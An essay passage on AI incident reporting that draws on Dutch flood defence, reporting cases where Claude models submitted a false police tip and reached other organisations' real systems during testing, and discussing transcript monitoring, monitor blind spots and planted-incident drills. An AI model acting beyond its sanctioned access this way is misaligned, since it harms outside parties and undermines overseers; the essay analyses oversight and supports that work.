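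In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Philadelphia police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

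A farmer whose house floods with seawater knows that a dike has failed, but even the victim of an AI incident may depend on the developer to learn about it. The police had the evidence in their own files for all 81 days of the delay, but they could not have told this tip from the other junk on the site.

An earlier case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests from the same outside supplier. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while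 collecting material to share with METR. In these they discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though a Claude model might share the blind spots of the Claude model it reviews.

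Two details are encouraging for overseers. Transcripts record a model's actions step by step, in more detail than a tide gauge records a storm. The missing incident was found because an outside evaluator was about to receive the records. Dike inspections had a similar effect, since an owner who knew the inspectors were coming had a reason to check his own stretch first.

### A gauge on the quay

Anyone can read a tide gauge, the people its readings reflect badly on cannot change them, and it measures in the same unit every year. Because the unit stayed the same, the Delta Commission could use records of ordinary storms to estimate how often extreme ones would occur. In the century up to 1958, the water at Hook of Holland rose above 2.91 metres seven times, above 2.97 four times, above 3.00 twice and above 3.28 once. The commission extended that series upward to estimate how rare 5 metres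 would be, but acknowledged that the extension was very uncertain.

Incident reports could give AI overseers a similar series, letting them use many small events to estimate the chance of a large one. This works only if small and large events come from the same process. The tides and winds at Hook of Holland change slowly, but developers replace their models every few months, so last year's incidents came from a process that has since changed.

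The count also depends on how honestly companies report. Suppose they have 50 incidents in one year and report 10, then have 30 the next year and report 18. The published figure rises by 80 percent even though safety has improved, so the companies look worse for being more open. American aviation reduced this problem in 1976 by having NASA collect confidential reports of errors and near misses. Pilots who report an unintentional violation in time can usually avoid a penalty. The same protection would be harder to justify for an AI company than for a tired pilot, because the company sets the conditions under which its models work.

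Public databases cannot make up for what companies do not disclose. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry of 1 September in a public incident monitor, lists three affected organisations. This accurately reflected what Anthropic had disclosed by then, but the company disclosed a fourth incident eight days later.

### Which incidents the law counts

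California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their effect depends on how they define an incident. California's law mostly covers death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack by an OpenAI system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed this narrower one in 2025, which state senator Scott Wiener calls a mistake.

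Under a definition of a reportable incident like California's, the Dutch would not have had to report the high water of 1995, when the dikes held. That near miss led to more dike strengthening than the previous two decades of argument.

California's response resembles the one after 1953, although nobody had died. By 18 September 2026, alarm over the incidents had led Newsom to order new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, the Governor of California announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The vetoed bill had served as a ready-made plan. Its critics may still have been right about some of its defects, and lawmakers in a hurry are less likely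 to look for them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad, so errors made in haste could spread.

### Drills

Exercises can show whether a defence works before anyone needs it. In November 2008 about 10,000 people took part in a Dutch national exercise that simulated a large flood. Every September Rijkswaterstaat tests the Maeslantkering barrier by closing it, and crowds come to watch its two steel gates, each about as long as the Eiffel Tower is high, close off the shipping channel.

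An AI overseer could hold a similar drill by hiding a harmless fake incident in a developer's records and timing how long the company takes to find and report it. The 2026 benchmarks would be 81 days for the false tip and about seven months for the January break-in. The public can understand a count of days, and the counts would stay comparable when the models change. A company could learn to search only for fakes, so the overseer would have to vary them. The drill also wouldn't test whether the company could detect a model that avoids leaving traces.

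### Measurement without power

Before 1953 the Dutch had a gauge on the quay and a good idea of which dikes were weak, but the engineers with the figures had neither the money nor the authority to raise them. A developer's incident reports could likewise pile up in a government office that can only read them. After the October incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which was sensible but not required by law.

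The Maeslantkering is a better model than the reports of the 1940s. Its computers forecast the water level and close the barrier when they expect about three metres above sea level at Rotterdam. No minister has to decide during the storm whether the danger justifies stopping ships in one of the world's busiest ports. Engineers chose a level they expected the sea to reach about once in ten years, so the port knew roughly what it would lose.

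A rule for AI could work the same way. For example, if a developer took more than thirty days to find a planted incident, its agents would lose access to the live internet until it passed a second drill. The thirty-day limit is arbitrary, and a company could reasonably dispute it. The two sides should have that dispute before an incident, when neither knows which company the rule will restrict first.
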